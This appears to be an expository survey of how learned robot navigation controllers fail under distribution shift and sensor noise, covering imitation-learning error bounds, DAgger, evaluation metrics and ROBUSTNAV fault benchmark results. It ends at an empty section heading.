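# Distribution shift and sensor noise in robot navigation: how learned controllers fail on inputs unlike their training data

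## How a learned navigation controller works and how it is scored

A learned navigation controller is a neural network that steers a mobile robot. Several times a second or more, it turns readings from cameras, laser scanners or other sensors into a movement command, until the robot reaches its goal or runs out of time. Engineers train the controller on many practice runs, mostly in simulation, rather than writing its rules by hand. The sensors in those runs usually work perfectly, but a robot in use has dirty lenses, noisy scans and cameras that cut out. This change in the probabilities of inputs between training and use is called distribution shift, and it can cause a controller to fail even if its score on clean inputs was close to perfect. Robotics papers often call the controller a policy, and the robot together with its controller an agent.

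### One control step

The controller in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, 2026) uses a network that copies the wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, but its control loop is ordinary. The simulated robot carries two cameras and a laser scanner that measures distances up to 8 metres along 32 rays spread across 270 degrees. The controller runs 50 times a second. At each step, the software converts every measured distance r to 1 − r/8, so an obstacle 2 metres away becomes 0.75, contact becomes 1, and a ray that hits nothing within range becomes 0. These 32 numbers, the camera pixels, a touch signal and the direction of the goal make up the observation, which is everything the sensors deliver to the controller at one time step.

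The network combines the observation with what remains of earlier ones. Its internal state h, a long list of numbers, changes by the rule

h(t+1) = a·h(t) + (1 − a)·tanh(W·h(t) + x(t) + b)

where x(t) is the new input, W and b are weights that come out of training, and a, also learned, sets how much of the old state survives. A small readout network turns the state into a speed and a heading. The robot moves for 0.02 seconds, the sensors deliver a new observation from the new position, and the cycle repeats for at most 600 steps, or 12 seconds.

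The robot's movement determines what its sensors read next, so a bad command at one step also changes the input at the next. A reading can also keep influencing commands after it is no longer in the input, because part of the old state survives each update.

Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, trained some networks without this kind of memory, which work from the current input alone. Their laser version takes 24 numbers: 20 distances over a half circle, the distance and angle to the goal, and the previous action. It acts about five times a second. Their camera version takes a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, which is 76,800 numbers. Several image-processing layers reduce these to 256 numbers before they reach the part of the network that picks an action. Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues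 (2019), in *DD-PPO*, gave their network a depth image, the position of the goal and the previous action. It chooses among four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) write the controller as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, I) in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. This is the probability of each action a at time t given all observations o so far and the instruction I. The observations give only a partial view of the robot's situation. For example, a forward-facing camera does not show a chair behind the robot.

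### What the sensors measure

A colour camera records only the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel, so the network has to infer distance from appearance. A depth camera measures distance at each pixel, within a working range. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020), which set out the rules of a yearly competition in the Habitat simulator, limited that range to between 0.5 and 6 metres.

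A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures distance along a set of beams. It covers a wide angle with few numbers and is unaffected by colour and texture, but it cannot detect obstacles outside its scanning plane. Wang and colleagues drove a real robot with LiDAR through ten places, and it collided only with stair structures below that plane.

The robot also needs some measure of where it is. In simulators this often comes from a "GPS+Compass" sensor, which gives the robot's position and heading relative to its starting point, normally without error. Despite its name, the sensor doesn't use satellites. The equivalent on a real robot is odometry, an estimate of the robot's own motion from one moment to the next, made for instance by counting wheel turns. Wheels slip, so the estimates contain errors, which add up over time. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation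 Agents*, asked researchers to state when a method assumes perfect odometry, because the assumption removes a good part of the problem.

### Reward and imitation

In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and a program gives the results a numerical score called the reward. Wijmans and colleagues set the reward at each step to the distance in metres by which the robot had come closer to the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route, minus 0.01. A 25-centimetre move straight towards the goal therefore earned 0.24, and a turn on the spot earned −0.01. The robot also earned a bonus at the end that depended on arriving by a short path. Their training algorithm, a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds up the rewards that followed each action, giving later ones less weight, and compares the total with the network's forecast. It makes actions whose total exceeds the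 forecast more probable and the others less probable, and it limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

The choice of reward matters a good deal for safety. Wijmans and colleagues' formula has no term for collisions, so hitting a wall lowers the reward only by wasting time. Wisniewski and colleagues rewarded their robot for reaching the goal and penalized it for hitting a wall. They also added a small penalty for every step to discourage the robot from standing still.

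Imitation learning does without a reward. A conventional planner, or a person, supplies the right command, and training shrinks the gap between that command and the network's. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi measured the gap as

ℓ = (v̂ − v)² + 2[1 − cos(θ̂ − θ)]

with v and θ for the planner's speed and heading and the hatted symbols for the network's. A heading 90 degrees off costs 2, and one in the opposite direction costs 4.

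A good planner rarely gets into trouble, so recordings of its runs contain few examples of recovery. A network trained only to copy these runs soon meets situations for which it has no example once it drifts off course. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi used a standard remedy called DAgger, in which the partly trained network drives, the planner labels each moment of the run with the command it would have given, and the labelled runs are added to the training data. They ran four rounds, reducing the planner's share of the driving to zero. A network trained this way can still inherit the planner's habits. Wang and colleagues note that the shortest-path planners behind most simulated datasets pass very close to obstacles, so the data provide too little guidance on safety margins.

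Both methods are hard to carry out without a simulator. Wijmans and colleagues trained for 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years of human experience at one step a second, in under three days on 64 graphics processors. Crashes in a simulator also cause no physical damage. The simulator has the complete floor plan, so a program can calculate the true distance to the goal for a reward, or the correct route for an expert to demonstrate. Anderson and colleagues recommended simulators because other groups can repeat an experiment exactly, but acknowledged that roboticists have long distrusted simulation results.

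Some of that distrust concerns the sensors. The competition that Batra and colleagues describe added no noise to the camera, depth or position readings beyond the flaws already in the building scans. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's laser scan is instantaneous and noise-free. Wang and colleagues found more motion blur and lens flare in images from their real robot than in simulated ones.

### End-to-end and modular systems

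All the controllers described so far are end-to-end, meaning one network, trained as a whole, turns sensor readings into movement. A modular system splits this work among components. Typically, one uses the sensors to build a map and track the robot's position on it (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM), another plans a route on the map, and a third drives the wheels along the route. One of the modular systems used for comparison in *GG-Nav* (2026) builds a map of free and occupied space from depth readings, marks the borders between explored and unexplored areas, and uses a pretrained network to score how well each region matches the object the robot is looking for. The components of a modular system can also be learned, so the boundary between modular and end-to-end systems is not sharp.

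Both designs are vulnerable to bad sensor data. *CompassNav* (2025) notes that in a modular system, sensor noise and drift in the position estimate degrade the map, and the errors then carry over to the planner. End-to-end networks have no explicit map to degrade, but *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) criticizes them for needing a lot of training data and transferring poorly from simulation to reality. Which design performs better has also depended on the amount of training. Wijmans and colleagues recount that an early study found classical mapping and planning better than learned networks trained for 5 million steps, while a later study found the reverse with 75 million steps.

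Wang and colleagues tested one system of each kind on a real wheeled robot, with 100 runs each. The end-to-end network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs but only 22% of real ones, and it hit something in 51% of the real runs. The other system uses a network to pick the next waypoint and leaves the driving to conventional mapping software. It succeeded in 66% of simulated runs and 51% of real ones, and it collided in 7% of the real runs. The second system also had a panoramic camera and a laser scanner, while the first had a single forward-facing camera, and Wang and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the architecture.

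### Three tasks

In point-goal navigation, a robot must reach a given position in a building without a map, such as a point 5 metres north and 10 metres east of its start. Wijmans and colleagues counted a run as a success if the robot issued its stop command within 0.2 metres of the target. The command matters because, as Anderson and colleagues argued, a robot that only passes through the target has not shown that it can recognise arrival.

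In object-goal navigation, the robot is given the name of an object, such as a chair or a television, instead of coordinates, and any instance of that object counts. Under Batra and colleagues' rules, the robot must stop at a place it can physically occupy, close to the object and with the object visible from there. They suggest 1 metre as an initial threshold for "close". In some versions, the object counts as visible if the robot could see it by turning its camera.

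In the third task, vision-and-language navigation, the robot must follow written or spoken directions, such as to leave the room and continue straight until it reaches the sink. It usually succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the right place, which is a generous margin. Wang and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, under which a robot told to stop outside a door fails if it stops just inside, and the success rate of their better system fell from 51% to 37%.

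The tasks differ greatly in difficulty even when every sensor works. *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) reports success rates of 98.8% on point-goal and 31.1% on object-goal for controllers using a colour camera. The object-goal controller had four times as much training but no position sensor. A fault that lowers success by 20 percentage points leaves most of the point-goal score but only about a third of the object-goal score, so studies of faults often report the fraction of the clean score that remains (a retention score) as well as the raw score.

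### Success rate, SPL and collisions

The success rate (SR) is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) notes that each test defines success in its own way. Commonly used distance thresholds range from 0.2 to 3 metres, so success rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

Anderson and colleagues introduced a measure that also takes account of the route. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

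SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · Lᵢ / max(Pᵢ, Lᵢ)

where N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed, Lᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path and Pᵢ the length of the path the robot took. Suppose the shortest path is 5 metres and the robot reaches the goal after 8. The run scores 5/8, or 0.625. Had it failed, it would have scored 0 whatever the length of its path.

Robots that behave quite differently can have the same average SPL. A robot that fails half its runs but takes the shortest path in the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but takes routes twice as long as necessary. SPL also does not separate near misses from complete failures. Batra and colleagues observe that a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores 0, the same as one that never moves. SPL does not penalise turning on the spot, and *Success Weighted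 by Completion Time* (2021) adds that it does not penalise pausing either. A robot that spins on the spot when its camera fails and then continues along the shortest route therefore keeps its full score, provided it stays within the time limit.

Used with care, the measure shows how much a controller depends on each sensor. On point-goal routes of 20 to 25 metres, Wijmans and colleagues' network with a depth camera scored about 0.95, while a network they trained with only the position sensor scored 0.3. Removing the position sensor lowered the score even more. A colour-camera network with the position sensor averaged 0.929 over the validation runs, but one trained without it reached only 0.15 after 2.5 billion steps.

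Neither SR nor SPL counts collisions. Anderson and colleagues listed contact with obstacles only as an optional extra measure, and later studies vary in how they treat it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count collisions separately, as the number of actions blocked by an obstacle. Wang and colleagues ended each real-robot run at the first collision. Some simulators let a robot slide along any wall it touches. Batra and colleagues switched this off in their competition because networks had learned to use the sliding to take, in effect, shortcuts through walls. This fails badly on a real robot whose bumper stops it on contact.

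Mahzarnia and Jamshidi count a run as a success if the robot ends up within 0.8 metres of the goal, however many times it has hit something on the way. One network they trained for comparison, built on a compact image-recognition model called MobileNet, succeeded in 41.2% of runs with both cameras and the laser switched off, using only the goal direction and the touch signal. It also averaged 219.9 collisions per run, so the success rate alone would make it seem better at coping without those sensors than it was. A low collision count can also mislead, because a stalled robot hits very little. Another comparison network, built on the EfficientNet image model, averaged 8.3 collisions per run and 85.2% success with all its sensors working. In an arena with unfamiliar surface textures, it averaged only 4.9 collisions but never reached the goal in 500 runs.

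## Distribution shift in a robot that acts on what it senses

Researchers usually model a robot with limited sensors as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state s contains everything relevant about the world at one moment, such as the robot's position and heading, the walls and the furniture. The robot has no direct access to s, but its sensors deliver an observation o with probability Z(o|s). The controller π turns the observations so far into an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), where P describes the dynamics, or how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, apply the model to robots that work from camera images, because a single image does not show the robot's velocity and can miss objects hidden behind others.

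Let d(s) be the share of its time that the robot spends in state s. The probability of an observation is then

p(o) = Σₛ d(s) · Z(o|s)

and distribution shift is any difference between p in training and p in use. For a controller with memory, p has to cover whole sequences of observations, since earlier readings also affect the output.

Many shifts in this sense do no harm. A robot that trained half in kitchens and half in corridors, and then works only in corridors, has a new p but loses nothing if it steers well in corridors. A shift does harm when it makes the robot more likely to meet inputs for which the network gives wrong commands, which are mostly inputs that were rare or absent in training.

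### Changes in the sensors, the surroundings and the dynamics

The observations can change because the sensors do (Z), because the robot meets a different mix of states (d), or because the same command now moves it differently (P), which also alters the mix of states. The ROBUSTNAV tests of Chattopadhyay and colleagues include all three changes. Their controllers are trained in 60 simulated apartments and tested in 15 others, so the surroundings are always new, which changes d. Dirt or a crack on the lens, or a field of view cut from 79 degrees to 39.5, changes Z. Other faults change P. In one, each forward move veers off by 10 degrees, so a 25-centimetre step ends about 4 centimetres to the side. In another, either the left-turn or the right-turn command does not work for the whole run.

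These faults call for different responses. A robot that can no longer turn left has to make nine right turns of 30 degrees to face left, so the best action in a given state has changed. Dirt on the lens makes the best action harder to work out from the image but doesn't change what that action is.

The boundary depends partly on what s includes. Low light, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues class as a visual corruption, changes Z if s includes only the robot and the furniture. If s also includes the lamps, a dark room is an unusual state and Z stays the same. The network receives the same dark image either way. A cracked lens or a noisy scanner changes Z under any sensible choice of s.

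Wisniewski and colleagues describe sensor faults with a version of the model in which an adversary alters the readings but not the true state. The adversary can be a feature of the environment as well as an attacker. In their maze, it is a rectangle, placed at random in each run, where the laser scan becomes noisy. Z therefore changes only inside the rectangle.

A sensor fault does not leave the mix of states alone for long, however. For a controller without memory, the chance of action a in state s is

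π(a|s) = Σₒ π(a|o) · Z(o|s)

Changing Z changes the action probabilities, even though the network's weights stay the same. The robot then drives differently and ends up in different places. A scanner fault alone therefore changes d as well, even if the building stays the same.

### Ordinary distances in an impossible scan

Suppose a robot faces a flat wall 2 metres away. Five neighbouring laser rays, 9 degrees apart, measure 2.10, 2.02, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.10 metres. Wisniewski and colleagues' fault adds separate random noise to each ray, which might change these readings to 3.1, 1.2, 2.6, 0.9 and 3.4 metres. Each of these distances is common in training, but together they describe a row of thin posts at alternating depths, which rooms don't have. If the noise is different at each step, the posts also appear to change depth several times a second.

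A scan can differ greatly from the training data even when every ray looks normal. Suppose a robot trains only at the centre of round rooms, half with a radius of 1 metre and half with a radius of 4 metres. Each of its 20 rays measures 1 metre half the time and 4 metres half the time, and all 20 readings always match. If a fault then sets each ray's reading to 1 or 4 metres independently, with equal probability, the statistics of any one ray are the same as in training. But the chance that all 20 readings match is now 2/2²⁰, or about 1 in 524,000, so almost every scan is new to the network.

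Distribution shift therefore concerns the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of whole combinations of values. In the round-room example, checking that each distance lies within its normal range would not detect the problem. The network is more sensitive to the noise because its layers compute weighted combinations of many rays. If it has learned to treat a jump between neighbouring rays as the edge of a doorway, it will respond to the noisy scan as though there were edges everywhere. The same reasoning applies across time. If a camera keeps sending the same picture while the robot drives forward, each frame is ordinary on its own, but a working camera could not produce that sequence.

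### How one error leads to the next

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a controller's errors affect its later inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this dependence violates the usual assumption in supervised learning that all inputs come independently from one distribution. Even with perfect sensors, a network trained on recordings of an expert will deviate from the expert somewhere. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) attributes this to the finite recordings and to the network's possible inability to reproduce the expert's decisions. A small deviation puts the robot in a slightly unusual state, where the network is less accurate and a further, larger deviation is more likely, a process called compounding error.

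*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The controller that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, because no recording showed how to get out of that position. More recordings of the planner did not help. Extra laps by a human driver did not help in a kart-racing game either, because they were so similar to earlier laps that the controller kept falling off the track.

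### The worst-case bounds

Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let a run last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from that of the expert π*, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10. A network that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can therefore have a total cost up to 10 higher than the expert's, out of a maximum of 100.

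In bad cases, the time a robot spends off course can grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, T. If a robot makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, about 9.5% of its 100-step runs contain a mistake, and it spends an average of 4.9 steps per run off course. In 200-step runs, the average is 18.8 steps, nearly four times as many. Ross and colleagues cite constructed problems in which the extra error grows with T².

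They also proved a better bound for a network whose error rate is low in the states that it visits itself:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is an average over the states the network itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small. In the example, the limit on the extra cost is Tε = 0.1 for u = 1 and 0.5 for u = 5. If one wrong turn sends the robot down a staircase, u can be close to T, and the limit rises back to about 10.

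Ross and colleagues use DAgger to reduce the error rate in those states by having the expert label the network's own runs with the correct commands. In round i, the expert chooses each action with probability βᵢ and the current network chooses it otherwise. The average of βᵢ over the rounds must approach zero. In the simplest schedule, the expert drives throughout the first round and the network drives in all later rounds. After the last round, the program keeps the network that did best in validation.

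In the kart game, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., halving the expert's share of control each round worked slightly better than dropping it at once. The average distances were 3,030 and 2,980, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Ross and colleagues suspect that without the expert's help, the early controllers got stuck and filled the data with examples of the same spot.

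The guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to the bound and holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, some available controller imitates the expert well over all the collected states, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The linear controllers in the two games fit that last condition far better than a deep network does. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when the expert is a person, constant switching between person and network makes the system oscillate, so the person struggles to give useful corrections. A planner in a simulator does not have this problem. For human experts, a variant called HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over.

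### When the quadratic growth appears

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weakened the usual argument for DAgger over plain copying, which had rested on the T² bound for over a decade. They count disagreements per run instead of per step. The copy and a deterministic expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same along either one's path. The copy's extra loss is at most this chance times T. In the example above, the chance is 9.5%, which gives a limit of 9.5, almost the same as the earlier limit of 10.

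Foster and colleagues train the network with the logarithmic loss, log(1/q), where q is the probability that the network gives to the expert's action. With n demonstrations, the chance that the network disagrees with the expert at any point in a run then falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. The number of demonstrations needed for a fixed total cost therefore grows in proportion to the run length T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. In their tests on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not significantly increase the gap to the expert.

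The proof requires a deterministic expert, a network that applies the same weights at every step, and an expert that the network can represent exactly. Quadratic growth can return without these conditions. The last condition is a problem for robots because the planner that supplies the correct commands in a simulator knows the robot's true position and the floor plan, while the controller has only its sensors. If the readings leave the state uncertain, no controller can match the planner at every step, so the new result is least certain to hold for a robot with poor sensors. Song and colleagues derived a bound on the loss from this mismatch, in which the uncertainty about the state adds up over the whole run.

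It also does not carry over to continuous commands. Wijmans and colleagues' controller picks one of four actions and can match an expert exactly, but Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's network outputs a speed and a heading, which will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. For example, an error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% a step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. In one of their simulations, sending no commands eventually did better than any of the learned controllers.

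The result applies to controllers that learn only from recordings and respond smoothly and deterministically to the state, or with the same random noise added everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues found less error in controllers that commit to several actions at a time, and proved that plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The underlying reason, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), is that a good fit to expert data only shows that the network matches the expert near the expert's own path. The result comes from worst cases built to be hard, and a slow wheeled robot that stands still when its commands stop probably tolerates errors much better.

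Another exception arises when the expert's answers are noisy but the sensors work normally. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that in this setting, learning from recordings alone can depend exponentially on the length of the run, while a method that queries the expert during the learner's own runs avoids this.

Fewer experiments measure how much compounding error matters in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why robot arms often do better when they carry out several actions before taking a new observation. The standard explanation is that errors have fewer chances to build up when the controller makes fewer decisions. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues reduced compounding error with HG-DAgger, and separately replaced an expert that relied on memory with one that used only the current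 state. Changing the expert had a much larger effect on how many actions the arm should carry out between observations. A controller that receives only the last frame or two cannot reproduce a decision that depended on something earlier. The study used at least 200 demonstrations per task and did not test navigation, so compounding error may well matter more for a robot with less data or longer runs.

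### A fault raises the error rate itself

All of these bounds start from an error rate measured with working sensors. Compounding error begins with a rare mistake and grows as the robot moves away from familiar states. With a sensor fault, the robot can choose wrongly at the first step, even in a corridor it has driven through many times, because the scan is unlike any in training.

The inequalities still hold under a fault if ε is measured again with the faulty sensor, but ordinary training does nothing to keep the new ε small. If noise makes the network choose wrongly at 20% of steps, with T = 100 and u = 1, the better bound rises from 0.1 to 20. The T²ε bound rises to 2,000, which is uninformative because the total cost of a run cannot exceed 100.

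DAgger adds states that the expert avoids, such as a position too close to a wall, but it records them through the same working sensors, so it does not close this gap by itself. The network learns what a clean scan looks like near the wall and how to move away. It does not learn how to handle a noisy scan in the middle of the room unless someone also runs the procedure with faulty sensors.

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning make their own mistakes in training and learn from the consequences, so they depend less on an expert's choice of states. But their training still uses a single Z if the simulated sensors always work.

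Researchers can measure the two effects separately in a simulator. First, the planner drives while the network receives the faulty readings, and the program counts how often the network would have chosen a different action. The robot stays on the planner's path, so these errors come from the fault alone. Then the network drives with the same fault. If it disagrees with the planner more often than before, the increase comes from being in places its own errors have led it to.

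## Noisy and degraded readings

Sensor noise means that a sensor delivers its readings on time but with wrong values. A camera with water on its lens still sends an image of the usual size and format at every step, so the controller turns it into a command as usual. Some errors change at random from frame to frame, like the grain in a picture taken at dusk, and a network with memory can in principle average them out. A crack in the lens stays in the same place for the whole run, so averaging does not remove it.

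### How each fault changes a reading

ROBUSTNAV, the 2021 benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, defined seven faults for colour cameras, and *SpikingNav* (2026) still tests controllers on all of them. One is speckle noise, the grain that a camera itself adds to an image. A program imitates it by replacing each pixel value I with

I′ = I + I · n

where n is a separate random number for each pixel, from a bell curve centred on zero. With n = 0.2, a bright value of 200 becomes 240 and a dark value of 20 becomes 24, so bright areas change most.

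Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, averages in all directions, while motion blur, which imitates the jolting of a moving robot, averages along a line. Both soften edges but barely change large areas such as floors and walls. To imitate low light, the program lowers the brightness of every pixel. Spatter covers parts of the picture with water droplets or specks of dirt, and the cracked-lens fault overlays the image of a crack.

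A narrower field of view differs from these because every pixel is correct. The network takes images of a fixed size, so halving ROBUSTNAV's usual viewing angle makes objects straight ahead appear about 2.3 times as wide and cuts off the sides of the scene. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) raises the cameras of two instruction-following systems by 0.6 metres, a related change that gives them clear pictures from an unusual height.

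*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies eight faults to colour images. The low-light fault darkens the picture unevenly, because indoor lamps light only part of a room. A second version adds the noise an image sensor produces in the dark, including random variation in how much light arrives and faint stripes along the rows. Other faults add lens flare or a black disc in the middle of the picture, which represents a smudge. The black-out fault turns whole frames black at random, which makes the reading missing rather than noisy, but it counts towards the colour scores.

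They also define four faults for depth cameras:

- Gaussian jitter adds a random error to the measured distances. Cheap cameras produce it, especially at long range.
- Missing pixels imitate glass and shiny surfaces, where the camera measures no distance or one that is far too long.
- Multipath echoes affect cameras that time how long their own light takes to return. In a corner, some of the light bounces off a second surface first, so the measured distance is too long.
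- Quantization rounds distances to coarse steps, as some systems do to save bandwidth. Rounding to the nearest 10 centimetres, for example, moves a reading by at most 5.

Laser scanners suffer from jitter too, as in the noisy part of Wisniewski and colleagues' maze.

### Colour faults with and without a depth camera

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their controllers on clean images, with only slight randomness in the robot's movements. Each image first passes through ResNet-18, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, which stays fixed while the later layers learn to navigate. The tests covered 1,100 point-goal runs and 1,095 object-goal runs in the 15 new apartments, with at most 300 actions per run. Five of the seven faults have severity levels from 1 to 5, and the table gives percentage success rates at level 5.

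| Fault | Point-goal, colour only | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-goal, colour only | Object-goal, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Motion blur | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Defocus blur | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |
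| Narrow view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Spatter | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |

For the point-goal controller with only a colour camera, low light reduces success by 4 percentage points and spatter reduces it by 65. Success also falls at different rates as each fault becomes more severe. In a repeat of the tests with three random seeds, speckle left 89.2% success at level 3 and 66.7% at level 5. Spatter had already cut success to 38.4% at level 3, and raising the level to 5 reduced it by less than 4 more points.

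Spatter reduced the completion rate much more on long routes than on short ones. With spatter, the robot completed 74.9% of routes shorter than about 2.3 metres but only 10.2% of those longer than 4.4 metres. Without a fault, it completed at least 97.9% of the routes in each group. Errors have more time to build up on a longer route, as the previous section described. Short routes are probably also straighter, and on a straight route the position sensor alone gives the right direction.

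Faults can be much worse together than their separate effects suggest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured a success rate of 82.1% with a cracked lens alone, 95.7% with motion blur alone, and 26.0% with both. If each fault had reduced success by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate with both would have been about 79%. A real robot with a cracked lens also shakes as it drives, so tests of single faults can overstate its performance.

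With a depth camera, the point-goal controller was barely affected by most of the colour faults, and even with spatter it succeeded in 98.9% of runs. However, the depth readings in these runs were clean, and the position sensor gave the exact direction and distance of the goal. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues added realistic noise to the depth readings, success with a clean colour image fell to 85.3%, and SPL, which accounts for path length, fell from 84.6% to 59.7%. Low light and speckle, which had not reduced success when the depth readings were clean, now lowered it further, to 77.9% and 75.1% respectively.

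Occupancy Anticipation, a map-building system that won the 2020 point-goal competition in the Habitat simulator, showed a similar pattern. In noise-free conditions, spatter cut the success rate of its colour-only version from 88.9% to 47.5% and lengthened the average run from 241 to 728 steps. It did not harm the performance of a version with a depth camera. Under the competition's noisy conditions, however, spatter lowered the depth version's success rate from 65.9% to 41.6%. A depth camera therefore protects a robot from a dirty colour lens only when the depth readings and the rest of the system work well.

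In object-goal navigation, every colour fault cut the colour-only controller's success by about two thirds or more. Adding depth helped here too, but the losses were still large. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think depth probably helped mainly because the depth version was better to begin with. That can only be part of the reason, because the depth version led by less than 5 points on clean images and by 10 to 17 points under every fault except the narrow view. A depth camera shows where the walls are even when the colour image is bad, but it helps less in telling an apple from a tennis ball, which may be why the losses remain large.

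Rajic (2022), in *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, ran similar tests on two successful entries to the 2021 Habitat competition, using 42 combinations of camera and movement faults. Both did worse overall. One still coped well with low light, blur and speckle, which Rajic attributes to its builders' deliberate work on robustness. Neither coped with a narrower view, altered colours or random shifts of the image. The builders of the other entry shared it privately with Rajic, so other groups may struggle to repeat that half of the comparison.

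### What the robot does under a fault

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also recorded how runs went wrong. In point-goal navigation with a colour camera, the average number of moves blocked by an obstacle rose from 2.6 per run to 14.6 with defocus blur and 8.6 with speckle. The average final distance from the goal rose from 0.11 metres to 1.19 with blur and 1.63 with speckle. The robot's closest approach during the run also worsened, to about a metre in both cases, so in many runs it never got near the goal.

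However, the robot almost never stopped in the wrong place. With defocus blur, it issued only 0.5% of its stop commands outside the permitted radius, about the same as with clean images. Nearly all of the failed runs, about a quarter of the total, must therefore have used up their 300 actions with the robot either stuck or wandering. Since its position sensor still measured the distance to the goal correctly, a bad image had little effect on the decision to stop.

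The object-goal robot has no such sensor and must recognise its target. Even with clean images, 61.8% of its stop commands came at places that did not count as success. This rose to 78.9% with defocus blur and 73.5% with speckle. The robot also failed to stop on 77.8% of the steps it spent within reach of a visible target with clean images, and on 93.7% with defocus blur. These last two figures overstate the problem, because a robot that takes one extra step before stopping already scores 50%. The point-goal robot scored 54% on this measure while succeeding in almost every run.

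To measure how much the stopping errors mattered, Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the simulator end each run as soon as the target was in range. This raised object-goal success by 7.1 points with clean images, 14.0 with defocus blur and 15.0 with speckle. The gap between clean and blurred images shrank only from about 26 points to about 19, so most of the damage from blur happens earlier, while the robot is still looking for the object. A real stopping mechanism would probably gain less, because this test also counts a run as a success when the robot passes the target by chance.

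When each forward move veered off course, the point-goal robot still succeeded in 95.7% of runs, but it hit obstacles an average of 11.8 times per run, more often than with speckle noise. Adding defocus blur raised the average to 21.1.

### Why image-classification tests do not predict the damage

Computer-vision researchers have long tested how image faults affect classifiers, but the results can be a poor guide to how the same faults affect robots. To compare the two, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the seven faults on ResNet-18 alone, the same network that processes the controller's images. Motion blur cut its accuracy at naming the object in a photograph from 69.8% to 10.1%, but the robot that used it still reached its goal in 95.7% of point-goal runs. With spatter, classification accuracy was higher, at 19.7%, but the robot reached its goal in only 33.6% of runs.

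Ranking all seven faults by severity gives almost unrelated orders for classification and point-goal navigation, with a rank correlation of 0.04 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Seven faults are a small sample, and the severity levels are somewhat arbitrary. But an object detector trained on simulated rooms showed a similar mismatch. Its score fell from 62.9 to 8.0 with spatter and to 6.6 with low light, while spatter harmed point-goal navigation far more than low light did.

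The difference makes sense because a point-goal controller already has the direction of the goal and needs its camera mainly to find open floor. A blurred floor still looks like a floor, but droplets add edges and dark shapes that may resemble obstacles close to the robot. Nobody has published a test of this explanation for spatter. A designer who chooses an image network because it classifies blurred photographs well therefore cannot assume that the robot will benefit.

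### Colour and depth faults in current systems

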